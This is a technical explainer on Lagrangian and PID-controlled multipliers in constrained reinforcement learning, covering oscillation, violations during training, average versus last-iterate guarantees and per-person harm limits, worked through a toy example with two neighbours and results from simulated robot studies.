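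To prove convergence, Platt and Barr tracked the system's total energy, which is ½|x′|² + ½α·g² when we include the step size. The energy changes at the rate −x′·A·x′. If A is positive definite, meaning that it resists movement in every direction, and the policy stays within bounds, the energy keeps falling until the policy comes to rest at the limit. The proof still allows many swings before the policy settles.

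Without curvature, nothing damps the oscillations. Platt and Barr ran into this problem when trying to recover a codeword from a noisy signal. Their objective was linear, so the plain method oscillated without settling until they added a quadratic penalty, which is the idea behind augmented Lagrangians.

The earlier choice between a loud tool and a silent one has no curvature either. If p is the probability of using the loud tool, the return is 4 + 6p and the neighbour's harm is 6p. The equations of motion become p′ = 6 − 6λ and λ′ = α(6p − 3), which combine into p″ + 36α(p − ½) = 0. An agent that starts by always using the loud tool will swing indefinitely between always and never using it, taking the neighbour's harm from 6 to 0 and back.

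### Ana on her own

Setting c = 0 in the Ana and Ben example separates the two people, so that Ana's harm is simply x, the hours of work beside her home. Her part of the task loss is ½(x − 4)², which gives

x′ = 4 − x − λ and λ′ = α(x − 3),

and therefore

x″ + x′ + α(x − 3) = 0.

The curvature of the task loss gives a damping strength of 1, and the forcing term is α(x − 3). The system comes to rest at x = 3 and λ = 1. Trying a solution of the form e^(rt) gives r² + r + α = 0. When α > 1/4, the roots are complex and harm oscillates. For smaller α, harm falls to 3 without crossing it.

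The table shows training starting from x = 4 and λ = 0. The last column gives Ana's total excess harm over training.

| α | Multiplier when harm first reaches 3 | Lowest harm | Next peak in harm | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | harm only approaches 3 | none below 3 | none | 4.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 2.84 | 3.03 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 2.56 | 3.20 | 0.81 |

With α = 4, harm first falls to the limit when the multiplier is 2.25, more than twice its correct value of 1. The equation for x′ gives λ = 1 − x′ when x = 3, so the multiplier is too high by exactly the rate at which harm is still falling. The agent keeps cutting its work until harm is 2.56. By the time harm has climbed back to 3, the multiplier has dropped to about 0.45, which is too low, and harm exceeds the limit again, this time by 0.20.

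Oscillation depends on how fast the multiplier changes relative to the policy. If the policy learns at a rate η instead of 1, oscillation begins at α > η/4. Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs have relied on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy, and that many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. With the slow multiplier in the first row of the table, Ana's harm never oscillates, but her total excess is about five times as large as with α = 4.

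Units also strongly affect oscillation. If we multiply a person's harm and limit by k, both g and ∇g grow by a factor of k, and the forcing term grows by k², so the earlier change from hours to minutes (k = 60) required a dual step size 3,600 times smaller. Platt and Barr observed that raising k first produces damped oscillation, and raising it further makes the oscillation faster and convergence slower.

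### Oscillation in simulated robots

In 2020 Stooke and colleagues found the same behaviour in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot earns reward by reaching goals and has to limit its contact with hazards. Each task had only one limit, and it did not concern harm to people. In most tasks, the plain method made hazard contact oscillate, or overshoot the limit and settle slowly.

The paper's clearest example is DoggoButton1, where a four-legged robot with 12 joints had a cost limit of 200. The multiplier rose and fell a quarter of a cycle (90 degrees) behind the cost. A running total of the cost minus the limit lags in the same way, because it grows fastest when the cost is highest and peaks when the cost has fallen back to the limit.

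They also tried a wide range of dual step sizes on DoggoGoal2, a harder task with a limit of 50. As the step size increased, the swings in cost became shorter and smaller and eventually disappeared. This looks like the opposite of Ana's table, where a larger α produces bigger swings.

The starting point may explain some of the difference. Ana's harm starts above the limit, whereas an untrained robot may not yet move well enough to hit much. If Ana's example starts at x = 0 instead, the multiplier stays at zero until harm passes 3, and a faster multiplier reduces the first overshoot. Harm peaks at 3.74 for α = 0.25, 3.55 for α = 1 and 3.36 for α = 4. The robots were also still learning their task, which kept changing the upward pressure on cost. A faster multiplier responds to such changes sooner.

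In DoggoButton1, raising the step size from 0.001 to 0.1 removed the oscillation in cost but also lowered the robot's long-run return. The weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ), jumped between its extremes during the first 500 learning iterations, so the robot was often learning almost nothing about its task. Noise makes such jumps more likely. If the estimate of Ana's harm is typically off by 0.5, a step size of 4 turns that error into a shift of 2 in her multiplier, whose correct value is only 1. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the widely used software library OmniSafe, warns that a large step size or starting multiplier may reduce the reward, while a small one may lead to violations.

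In more recent experiments, Yu and colleagues measured how often the plain method breaks its limit. They trained two simulated walking robots, Ant and Walker2d, with a cost limit of 25. Cost exceeded the limit in 38.7% of the logged updates for Ant and 41.7% for Walker2d. The average excess in those updates was about 8 for Ant and 12 for Walker2d. Yet in their main comparison, the same method finished with an average cost below the limit on both robots, so the final results alone don't show these violations.

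Their own method moved the multiplier at least ten times as far per update on average, but it was over the limit in only 6.7% and 13.0% of updates. A multiplier that barely moves is therefore not evidence that people are safe, because it may be responding too slowly.

Zhang and colleagues report higher violation rates on two tasks with simulated cars. They combined the plain method with four learning algorithms, and it broke the limit for 55% to 81% of training. Yu and colleagues used different tasks, so the figures are not directly comparable, but violations took up a large part of training in both studies.

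Some violations last until the end of training. Yu and colleagues also compared methods on HASARD, a benchmark in which the agent sees first-person images. The plain method finished over the limit in 15 of 18 settings, though by less than 15% in all but one of them. Integral control could produce such a small, lasting excess if the correct multiplier kept rising, for example because the agent was still getting better at its task. The multiplier can rise only while harm is above the limit. If the correct value grows by 0.01 per update and α is 0.1, harm must stay 0.1 above the limit for the multiplier to keep up.

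### Adding up the violations for each person

The share of updates over the limit treats a tiny excess and a huge one alike. Stooke and colleagues instead add up the size of the excess over all the policies met during training. They had a single cost, but with several people we can keep a separate sum for each:

V_i = Σ_k max(0, J_i(π_k) − d_i),

where π_k is the policy in round k. If Ana's expected harm is 5, 4, 2 and 3 in four rounds and her limit is 3, her sum is 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 3. The round in which she suffered only 2 does not offset the others. Like the limits, the sums should not be pooled across people.

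Under the plain update, a multiplier that starts at zero can reach its correct value λ_i only if this sum of excesses is at least λ_i/α. When c is 0.5, Ana's and Ben's correct multipliers are both 4/3, so with α = 0.1 each person's excesses must add up to at least 13.3 units during training. These units measure expected harm per episode, so if each round has 16 episodes, 13.3 units amount to about 213 units of actual harm above the limit.

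The floor is higher for people whose limits reduce task reward more. Someone with a correct multiplier of 4 would accumulate at least 40 units at the same step size, three times as much as Ana, if their harm is measured on the same scale. Using a single α for everyone therefore causes the most excess harm to the people whose limits reduce task reward most.

Raising α lowers the floor on total excess harm but adds excess through oscillation. When Ana is on her own and her correct multiplier is 1, the floor is 4 for α = 0.25, 1 for α = 1 and 0.25 for α = 4. Her totals in the table are 4.00, 1.36 and 0.81. Her total equals the floor at the smallest step size, but at the largest, more than two thirds of it comes from oscillation.

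Stooke and colleagues plotted final return against summed violations for a range of step sizes. With the plain method, no step size gave both a high return and low summed violations. They achieved both only by adding another term to the multiplier update, as part of PID control.

### Would a fixed multiplier do better?

A designer who knew the right multiplier in advance could fix it from the start and avoid these dynamics. To test how well this works, Spoor and colleagues trained simulated robots with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, with ten runs for each value. They plotted the final return and cost against the multiplier, which they call a λ-profile. The best fixed multiplier for a given limit is where the cost curve crosses that limit. It varied between tasks, and they found no general rule for guessing it.

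The first version of Spoor and colleagues' study covered four navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. Learned multipliers matched the best fixed multiplier on Circle and Goal and beat it on Button and Push. They attribute the advantage to the very different course learning takes when the multiplier can change.

They later added four tasks in which a robot has to run as fast as it can under a speed restriction. The table compares the fixed multiplier chosen from the λ-profile with the plain learned one, averaged over the last 5% of training:

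| Robot | Cost limit | Return, fixed | Cost, fixed | Return, learned | Cost, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 | 6.3 | 1,683 | 24.5 |
| Walker2d | 25 | 2,669 | 3.0 | 3,128 | 22.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 2,862 | 4.8 | 2,746 | 22.3 |
| Ant | 25 | −2,602 | 0.5 | 3,387 | 27.8 |
| Hopper | 400 | 1,980 | 429 | 1,683 | 358 |
| Walker2d | 400 | 4,334 | 410 | 3,400 | 382 |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 4,089 | 284 | 2,940 | 315 |
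| Ant | 400 | 4,023 | 506 | 2,727 | 323 |

At the cost limit of 25, the fixed multipliers left most of the permitted cost unused, while the learned ones finished close to the limit, and slightly above it for Ant. At 400, the fixed multipliers earned more reward on every robot but exceeded the limit on three of the four, while the learned ones stayed within it on all four.

Individual runs varied widely. The return of −2,602, for example, has a standard deviation of 6,697, which suggests that a few very poor runs pulled the average down. Reading a multiplier off a smoothed profile also introduces some error. Still, finding these fixed values took 250 training runs per task, and they controlled the final cost less well than a multiplier learned in a single run. The comparison covers only the end of training, and Spoor and colleagues confirm that the learned multipliers oscillated earlier in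 training.

### When violations during training harm someone

Whether those earlier violations matter depends on where the agent learns. In a simulator, a policy that does 6 units of harm to Ana hurts no real person. Spoor and colleagues therefore ask whether designers should try to reduce violations during training at all, or just deploy the best policy found. They point out that Lagrangian methods were never meant to enforce a limit at every step. Even in a simulator, oscillation slows convergence, as Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) note in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*. They regard oscillation as critical where violations would disrupt a physical system or compromise safety.

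If the agent trains beside Ana's real home, she suffers the excess harm of every round. Stooke and colleagues therefore state the problem more strictly, so that ideally every policy reached during training respects the limit, not only the last one. If one unit of time in Ana's example is a week and α = 4, her harm is over the limit for most of the first week and again from the middle of the third week until early in the fifth, and the quieter period in between does not make up for the sleep she has lost.

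One precaution is to train with a stricter limit than the real one. With α = 4 and a training limit of 2.75, the second peak in Ana's harm is just under the real limit of 3. The stricter limit doesn't prevent the overshoot in the first week, when the multiplier is still climbing from zero, and it permanently reduces work beside her home by a quarter of an hour.

Training in a simulator first can help with that first week. If the agent starts with the policy and multipliers it learned there, the multipliers only have to change by the difference between their simulated and real values. In the two-person example with α = 0.1, suppose the simulator gives Ana a multiplier of 1.2 when the correct value is 4/3. The floor on her excess harm then falls from 13.3 units to 1.3. The benefit depends on how well the simulator models Ana's harm. If it underestimates that harm, her multiplier may start much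 too low and the policy may start well above her limit.

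## What an average over training hides

Harm that swings around a limit can still meet it on average. If Ana's expected harm alternates between 4 and 2, it averages 3, which is exactly her limit, although every second policy exceeds it. So a designer who reports that training met the limits might mean any of these:

- Averaged over all the policies the agent held during training, each person's expected harm is within their limit.
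- Under the last iterate, the policy held at the end of training, each person's expected harm is within their limit.
- In every single episode, the harm each person actually suffers is within their limit.

Most theory about primal-dual training proves only the claim about averages, as Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. A small example shows how little that guarantee can protect the people concerned.

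### An agent that never settles

Suppose each episode is one job, which the agent can do in two ways. Action a does 6 units of harm to Ana and none to Ben, while action b does 6 units to Ben and none to Ana. Both earn a reward of 1, and each person's limit is 3. If λ_1 is Ana's multiplier and λ_2 is Ben's, the Lagrangian is 1 − 3λ_1 + 3λ_2 for action a and 1 + 3λ_1 − 3λ_2 for action b. An agent that always takes the action with the higher Lagrangian therefore chooses a when Ana's multiplier is lower and b when Ben's is.

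Suppose the step size α is 0.1 and both multipliers start at zero. The actions are tied, so say the agent picks a. Ana's harm is 3 above her limit and her multiplier rises to 0.3, while Ben's stays at zero. The agent now prefers b, which brings Ana's multiplier back to zero and raises Ben's to 0.3. It then prefers a again, and the cycle repeats forever. A smaller step size doesn't stop the switching. With α = 0.001, the multipliers alternate between 0 and 0.003, and the agent still switches every round.

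After 100 rounds, each person's harm has averaged 3, but the policy in every round gave somebody 6. Ana's summed violations, V_1, are 150, but her total is zero if rounds below her limit offset the rounds above it. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call this error cancellation and stress that it reflects real oscillation, not just a loose proof.

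They demonstrated it on a small, randomly generated problem with five states, five actions and one limit, in which reward and safety mostly conflicted. The plain method's average error shrank, but its individual policies kept breaking the limit until training ended. A larger learning rate made the swings faster but no smaller, whereas larger dual steps had shrunk them in Stooke and colleagues' robot experiments.

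To use a guarantee about averages, the designer has to store every policy from training and let the agent pick one at random. This is called a mixture policy. Lu and colleagues object that it takes a lot of memory and that any one of the stored policies may break the limits badly. If the agent picks only once, before it starts work, either Ana or Ben suffers a harm of 6 in every episode from then on. If it picks again for each episode, each person's total harm over 100 episodes will usually be between 240 and 360.

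Picking again each time is the same as using a single policy that tosses a fair coin. That policy meets both limits in expectation, because each person's expected harm is 3, but one of them still suffers a harm of 6 in every episode.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

With only these two actions, an agent that never randomises must break somebody's limit. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives a less artificial case. An agent moves between a base and two regions it has to monitor. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. The solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability, so that the agent spends a third of its time in each place.

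No fixed pair of multipliers leads the agent to this policy. If both are below 1, the agent returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there. If one is above 1 and higher than the other, the agent stays permanently in the corresponding region. If both are exactly 1, every place is worth the same, so every policy is equally good, including the right one.

This difficulty is general, and it also arose in the earlier choice between a loud and a silent tool. For any fixed multipliers, at least one of the best policies doesn't randomise. So when only a policy that randomises solves the constrained problem, the best multipliers leave the agent indifferent between that policy and at least one other, which may break the limits.

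The dual function shows where the information is lost. For actions a and b, D = 1 + 3|λ_1 − λ_2|, which is V-shaped with a crease along λ_1 = λ_2. Its minimum is 1, which equals the best permitted return, so there is no duality gap. The slope gives the harms of action a on one side of the crease and those of action b on the other. At the crease, the condition for a minimum determines only the average of the two actions' harms, which is 3 to each person, although neither action causes those harms.

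The same problem arises in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples and takes no actions. In *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021) wanted guarantees for the one model that training returns, since a classifier that fails its fairness requirement is useless however accurate it is. In *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026) explain that this is hard without convexity because the dual problem determines only a weighted average of the constraint values of several near-optimal models. Earlier researchers had returned randomised models for this reason.

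Rahimi and colleagues measure the problem as the distance between the constraint values implied by the dual problem and those of optimal models. Under their assumptions, the returned model can exceed its limits by up to this distance, no matter how much data it is trained on. If the dual function is differentiable at its minimum, the distance is zero and one model that doesn't randomise is enough.

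### Keeping the multipliers running after training

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* makes the multipliers part of the agent's state, because they may never lead to one good policy. During training, the agent learns the best response to each of many different multiplier values. After deployment, the system continues to measure harm and update the multipliers, and the agent reads their current values before it acts.

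The multipliers then serve as a memory. In the monitoring problem, each one tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on a region, and the agent goes there once it is far enough behind. An agent with memory can do without randomness entirely. It can spend exactly a third of its time in each place by repeating the cycle base, first region, first region, base, second region, second region.

The paper proves that the agent's long-run average meets every requirement with probability one, and that its reward falls short of the best possible by an amount proportional to the dual step size. The proof assumes Slater's condition, bounded rewards and unbiased measurements. In one test, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four respective regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

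Ordinary primal-dual training can also produce good averages if it never stops, but it reacts more slowly. In the three-place problem, the augmented agent switched in the same run that the multiplier passed the switching point, while the ordinary agent's policy switched roughly 8,000 runs later because the agent had to relearn what to do.

Ana and Ben would get a stronger guarantee than a limit on expected harm, since each person's own average over a long period would settle at or below 3. But the agent would reach that average by doing 6 units of harm to each of them in turn. It would also have to keep measuring the harm to them for as long as it worked there, and a faulty sensor in Ana's bedroom would immediately affect its behaviour.

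### Making the final policy converge

Other researchers change the training so that the policy settles down. One way is to reward the agent for the entropy of its policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, multiplied by a small weight τ. This smooths out the crease in the dual function, and each set of multipliers then has exactly one best response. In the example, the agent chooses action a with probability

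p = 1 / (1 + exp(6(λ_1 − λ_2)/τ)).

When the multipliers are equal, p is one half and both limits hold in expectation. Suppose Ana's multiplier starts at 0.3 and Ben's at 0, with step size α = 0.1 and entropy weight τ = 1.2. Ana's expected harm in the first four rounds is 1.09, 3.60, 2.71 and 3.14, so the swings die out. This happens only if τ is larger than 9α. If a smaller τ or a larger α breaks that condition, the agent goes back to switching.

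Many of these methods also shrink each multiplier slightly at every update, multiplying it by 1 − αμ for some small μ. This damps the multipliers, but a multiplier can then stay positive only if the person's harm stays above the limit. Once the multipliers settle, person i's harm exceeds the limit by μ·λ_i. In the earlier scheduling example, where the correct multipliers are 4/3, μ = 0.1 leaves both Ana and Ben about 0.13 over their limits. The excess is largest for the people whose limits reduce task reward most.

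In 2023, Ding, Wei and colleagues combined the two changes in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* and proved that the last policy comes within any chosen error of the best permitted one. They removed the remaining violation by training with a slightly stricter limit. They proved their results for one constraint and wrote that the theory extends readily to several. Müller and colleagues instead found the extension difficult, and managed it by allowing the multipliers a wider range than usual.

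Progress since then has mostly been in speed and in weaker assumptions. The table compares how much longer training must run to halve the error, ignoring logarithmic factors:

| Method | Number of limits | Steps needed to halve the error | Notable conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, with entropy | one | 64 times as many | every action keeps a minimum probability |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | one | slightly more | all best policies visit each state equally often, and an episode can start in any state |
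| Müller and colleagues | several | 1,024 times as many | episodes have a fixed length |
| Lu and colleagues | several | about 11 times as many | training starts from a nearly optimal policy for the initial multipliers |

Lu and colleagues take one policy step for each multiplier step. This is enough because the multipliers change so little at each step that the policy can keep up. At the end, they hold the multipliers fixed and train the policy a little longer. This is safe because, with entropy in the objective, there is only one best response to the fixed multipliers.

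All four results assume Slater's condition, finitely many states and actions, and exact knowledge of each policy's return and harm. Ding et al. and Lu et al. extend their analyses to simple approximations, but not to the large neural networks that most agents use.

The optimistic method in the table changes the update itself. A plain update uses the current excess, while an optimistic one extrapolates from the last two. If Ana's excess was 3 in the previous round and is 2 now, the multiplier moves as if the excess were 2·2 − 3 = 1. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) explains why plain updates fail in the simplest games between a policy and a multiplier. Each step moves the pair around the solution and slightly away from it. With a step size of 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by about 0.5%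 per step and doubles after about 139 steps.

Li, Ju and Shroff apply the optimistic method to language models. Here the policy is the model's probability of giving each response to a prompt, and each limit applies to a score averaged over prompts. The objective includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. They prove that the distance from the last policy and its multipliers to the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, if Slater's condition holds, scores are bounded and the reference model gives every response some minimum probability. The penalty matters because it stops the policy from jumping. In the two-action example, an agent that jumps to the better action every round keeps switching for ever, even with optimistic multipliers.

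That proof covers a model whose response probabilities can be set freely. For a network with adjustable weights, the paper proves only that training gets within some distance of the solution. How close it gets depends on the errors in each policy update and on the minimum response probability, which must be extremely small for long responses.

They also trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 27,000 prompts, with one limit on a safety cost. The optimistic version finished within the limit with a competitive reward, while the plain version was less safe at the end. They had deliberately chosen step sizes large enough to make the plain version unstable. The experiment is good evidence that the optimistic version still works with poor settings, but a carefully tuned plain version might have done as well.

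### Giving no credit for staying below a limit

Cancellation happens because the Lagrangian rewards the agent for harm below a limit. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, remove that reward. Their method, which can handle very many overlapping groups, returns a mixture of policies, and they warn that any one policy in it might violate the constraints badly. Their repair replaces each excess with its positive part, max(0, excess). With p as the probability of action a, the Lagrangian for Ana and Ben becomes

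1 − λ_1·max(0, 6p − 3) − λ_2·max(0, 3 − 6p).

If both multipliers are positive, the only best response is now p = ½, whereas under the ordinary Lagrangian all policies score the same when the multipliers are equal. Starting from zero, the agent might try a and then b, but after that both multipliers are positive and it chooses between a and b with equal probability every time. This works only if the agent can randomise within a single policy. If it has to commit to a or b, it still alternates, and both multipliers rise without end.

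How much protection a positive part gives depends on what the system averages before taking it. The table shows Ana's average excess in the two-action example:

| Harm used to compute the excess | Policies that alternate between a and b | One policy that tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| average over all policies | 0 | 0 |
| expected harm of each policy | 1.5 | 0 |
| actual harm in each episode | 1.5 | 1.5 |

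Eaton and colleagues take the positive part of the whole mixture's expected shortfall, which corresponds to the top row. They note that this still permits the same mixtures, so an even mixture of a and b passes. The repair helps during learning because a good round can no longer offset a bad one, which pushes the agent towards policies that each meet the limits in expectation. It does not limit the harm in a single episode, because the coin-tossing policy also passes, although Eaton and colleagues present it as useful where a single episode matters.

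Müller and colleagues apply the positive part to each policy separately, as in the middle row, and prove that the sum of these positive parts over K episodes grows no faster than about K^0.93. The share of episodes whose policy breaks a limit by more than a given amount therefore shrinks towards zero. It may shrink very slowly, since halving the upper bound on that share takes more than 10,000 times as many episodes. The method did much better than the bound in their simulations.

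Taking the positive part also makes noise more harmful. Suppose Ana's true expected harm is exactly at her limit of 3 and each estimate is typically off by 0.5. The errors cancel over many rounds, but their positive parts average about 0.2, so with α = 0.1 her multiplier rises by about 0.02 per round and never comes down. For this reason, Eaton and colleagues collect many sampled episodes in each round.

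### Limits that hold in every episode

To respect a limit within an episode, the agent has to know how much of it is left. Suppose an episode now consists of two jobs and each person's limit is 6 for the whole episode. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between a and b for each job meets both limits in expectation, but in half of all episodes it picks the same action twice and one person suffers 12. If the agent's state includes the harm done so far, it can choose a for one job and b for the other, so nobody suffers more than 6.

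*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) takes this approach by adding the cost accumulated so far to the state and lowering the reward when the agent breaks the limit, instead of penalising the expected total. The same method can also limit the probability of excessive harm, such as allowing at most one bad night in twenty. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a stricter version by Sootla and colleagues, in which the reward becomes minus infinity once the agent breaks the limit, so the best policy almost surely never breaks it. The 2026 paper uses a bounded penalty, which makes the analysis easier but aims at a weaker guarantee.

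Even the strict version protects people only after the agent has learned. Müller and colleagues point out that an agent in an unfamiliar environment can't know an action is harmful until someone has tried it, unless the designer supplies that knowledge in advance.

A limit on every episode can also reduce the reward much more than a limit on expected harm. With one job per episode, a limit of 3 rules out both a and b. If the agent may also decline the job, for no reward and no harm, it has to decline every time and earns 0. Under limits on expected harm, it could do every job and earn 1.

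## PID-controlled multipliers

With any kind of limit, the multiplier has to respond before people suffer much excess harm. The plain update responds late because it only adds up past excesses. In 2020 Stooke and colleagues replaced it with proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a standard engineering method for holding a quantity at a target.

A car's cruise control illustrates all three terms. Suppose the car reaches a hill and slows down. The proportional term opens the throttle in proportion to the shortfall in speed. On its own, it leaves the car slightly too slow, because it adds throttle only while there is a shortfall. The integral term adds up the shortfall over time and keeps opening the throttle until the car is back at the set speed. The derivative term responds to how fast the speed is changing, so it acts as soon as the car begins to slow.

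### One controller for each person

Stooke and colleagues wrote their update for a single cost. With several people, each person can have a controller, which receives a new estimate of that person's expected harm, J_i, in every round and computes

Δ_i = J_i − d_i

I_i ← max(0, I_i + Δ_i)

∂_i = max(0, J_i − J_i,prev)

λ_i = max(0, K_P·Δ_i + K_I·I_i + K_D·∂_i).

Δ_i is the current excess, I_i is the running total of excesses, and ∂_i is the rise in harm since the previous estimate, J_i,prev. The gains K_P, K_I and K_D weight these three terms, respectively. When K_P and K_D are zero, this is the plain update with dual step size K_I.

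The max in the last line keeps the multiplier from going negative. The max on I_i keeps the integral from going negative during a long period of harm below the limit, which would let the agent exceed the limit later. The max on ∂_i makes the derivative term oppose increases in harm but not decreases.

Suppose Ana's limit is 3, her running total is 2 and her harm then rises from 4 to 5. With K_P = 1, K_I = 0.1 and K_D = 0.5, her multiplier is 2 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 2.9. If her harm then falls to 3.5, her multiplier drops to 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. The plain update would have raised the multiplier from 0.4 to 0.45, because her harm is still above the limit.

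A proportional term also passes measurement errors straight to the multiplier. If the estimate of Ana's harm is typically off by 0.5 and K_P is 3, the error typically shifts her multiplier by 1.5. Stooke and colleagues therefore used a moving average for the proportional term, keeping 95% of the old average in each round and adding 5% of the new value. If the errors are independent, this cuts their typical size by 84%, but it also means the term uses information that is 19 rounds old on average.

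### How the proportional term damps the swings

The proportional term makes the multiplier change with the rate of change of harm as well as with the excess. In the notation of the mass on a spring, with β as the proportional gain,

λ′ = α·g + β·g′.

Since g′ = ∇g·x′, substituting this into the equation for x″ gives

x″ + (A + β·∇g∇gᵀ)·x′ + α·g·∇g = 0.

The new term, β·∇g∇gᵀ, adds damping only in the direction that changes this person's harm. It can't be negative, so it never reduces the total damping. A quadratic penalty on the excess has a similar effect.

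For Ana on her own, the equation becomes x″ + (1 + β)·x′ + α(x − 3) = 0. Harm oscillates only if (1 + β)² is less than 4α, so at α = 4 a proportional gain of 3 or more removes the oscillation. The table shows what happens when training starts at a harm of 4 with an empty running total and K_I = 4:

| K_P | Lowest harm | Next peak in harm | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.56 | 3.20 | 0.81 |
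| 1 | 2.81 | 3.03 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 2.98 | none above 3 | 0.28 |
| 10 | none below 3 | none | 0.25 |

With K_P = 3, Ana's multiplier starts at 3 and falls while her harm is still above the limit, so it is close to its correct value of 1 by the time harm reaches 3. One shallow dip follows, with no further swing.

No proportional gain can bring the total excess below 0.25. When harm settles at the limit, Δ and ∂ are both zero, so the integral term must supply the whole multiplier and K_I·I must equal 1. The earlier floor of λ_i/α therefore still applies, with K_I in place of α. The proportional term lets a designer raise K_I to lower this floor without causing large swings. Dropping the integral term would leave a permanent excess, which for Ana is 1/(1 + K_P), or 0.25 with K_P = 3.

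The agent that swung indefinitely between the loud and silent tools also settles. Its equation gains a damping term, 36β·p′, so any positive β makes the swings die out, and near the solution the agent ends up using each tool half the time.

Momentum, a common way to speed up neural network training, has the opposite effect on multipliers. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) proved in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* that the usual positive momentum amounts to a controller with a negative proportional gain. The multiplier then rises faster when harm is falling and more slowly when harm is increasing. In a small classification problem, their PI controller was the only method they tried that reached the correct multipliers.

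### What the derivative term can foresee

The derivative term adjusts the multiplier as if harm will keep rising as it has been. Suppose Ana's harm starts at 0 and rises because the agent is still learning its job. Under the plain update, her multiplier stays at zero until harm passes 3, and with K_I = 4 harm peaks at 3.36. Adding K_D = 1 makes the multiplier positive from the start and lowers the peak to 3.28. With K_D = 5 the peak is 3.18, but harm takes 8.3 units of time to reach the limit instead of 1.4, so the agent takes much longer to do all the work it is allowed.

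The proportional term can delay this warning. Below the limit, Δ is negative, so K_P·Δ offsets the derivative term. With K_P = 3 and K_D = 1, Ana's multiplier stays at zero until her harm reaches 2.5.

The equation of motion also shows why a derivative term needs the max. If the term responded to falls as well as rises, Ana's equation would be (1 + K_D)·x″ + x′ + α(x − 3) = 0. The term would act like extra mass, making x harder to start moving but also harder to stop. Stooke and colleagues warn that derivative control may be prone to instability.

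Noise is a bigger problem for the derivative term than for the others. If each estimate is off by 0.5, the difference between two of them is off by about 0.7, which would hide a true rise of 0.1 per round. The max keeps false rises but sets false falls to zero, so ∂ averages about 0.28 even when Ana's harm is steady. Stooke and colleagues smoothed this term too, and measured changes over 15 training iterations. A steady rise of 0.1 per round becomes 1.5 over that interval, which stands out from the noise, but the controller responds more slowly when a rise begins.

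### Results in Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues tested their controllers in Safety Gym, using cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200 in DoggoButton1. With K_I = 0.01 and no proportional term, the cost oscillated. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 eliminated the oscillations and kept the return high.

They then varied K_I over several orders of magnitude in four tasks, with K_P at 0, 0.25 or 1 and four runs per setting. The cost limits were 25 for PointGoal1, 50 for CarButton1 and DoggoGoal2, and 200 for DoggoButton1. In every task, the proportional term reduced the summed violations over a wide range of K_I below 0.1. At higher K_I, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference.

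In DoggoGoal2, both proportional gains gave combinations of high return and low summed violations that the plain update never reached, seemingly because control was steadier. In DoggoButton1, a fast plain update made the weight on cost jump between extremes. A controller with K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term kept the weight fairly steady, so the robot could learn its task in every iteration.

The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in DoggoButton1, with or without a proportional term. In another test, the limit rose after 5 million steps, from 10 to 35 in PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 in CarButton1. With derivative control, the cost rose to the new limit more gradually and overshot it less. This would be useful if Ana agreed to a higher limit partway through training.

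These results are good evidence that PID control damps a single multiplier in simulation, although the researchers tuned the gains by hand.

### Integral windup

An integral that grows during a long violation can keep a multiplier high well after the violation ends. Suppose the agent can't yet reduce Ana's harm, which stays 2 above her limit for 30 rounds. With K_I = 0.1 and no other terms, her multiplier reaches 6, although its correct value is 1. If the agent then learns to choose its best schedule in every round, it does no work beside her home for seven rounds. The multiplier takes another 32 rounds to come within 0.1 of its correct value. Ana is safe during this time, but the agent gives up work that her limit allows.

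Engineers call this windup. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) describes the general case, in which a controller's output hits its maximum or minimum while the integral keeps accumulating error. Back-calculation, one of the oldest remedies, adjusts the integral by feeding back the difference between the permitted output and the one the controller computed.

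A multiplier can't go below zero, so windup can also happen in the other direction. Without the max on I_i, 20 rounds with harm 2 below the limit would bring Ana's running total to −40. If her harm then rose to 1 above the limit, the total would take 40 rounds to return to zero.

Many systems also set a ceiling on the multiplier. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, keeps its multiplier between a fixed floor and a fixed ceiling. A ceiling on the multiplier alone doesn't stop windup, because the running total can still grow. The total needs a ceiling as well. The ceiling must also be above the correct multiplier, or the person's harm may stay over the limit permanently. For Ana and Ben, the correct multipliers sum to at most 4 by Slater's condition, so 4 is a safe ceiling for each.

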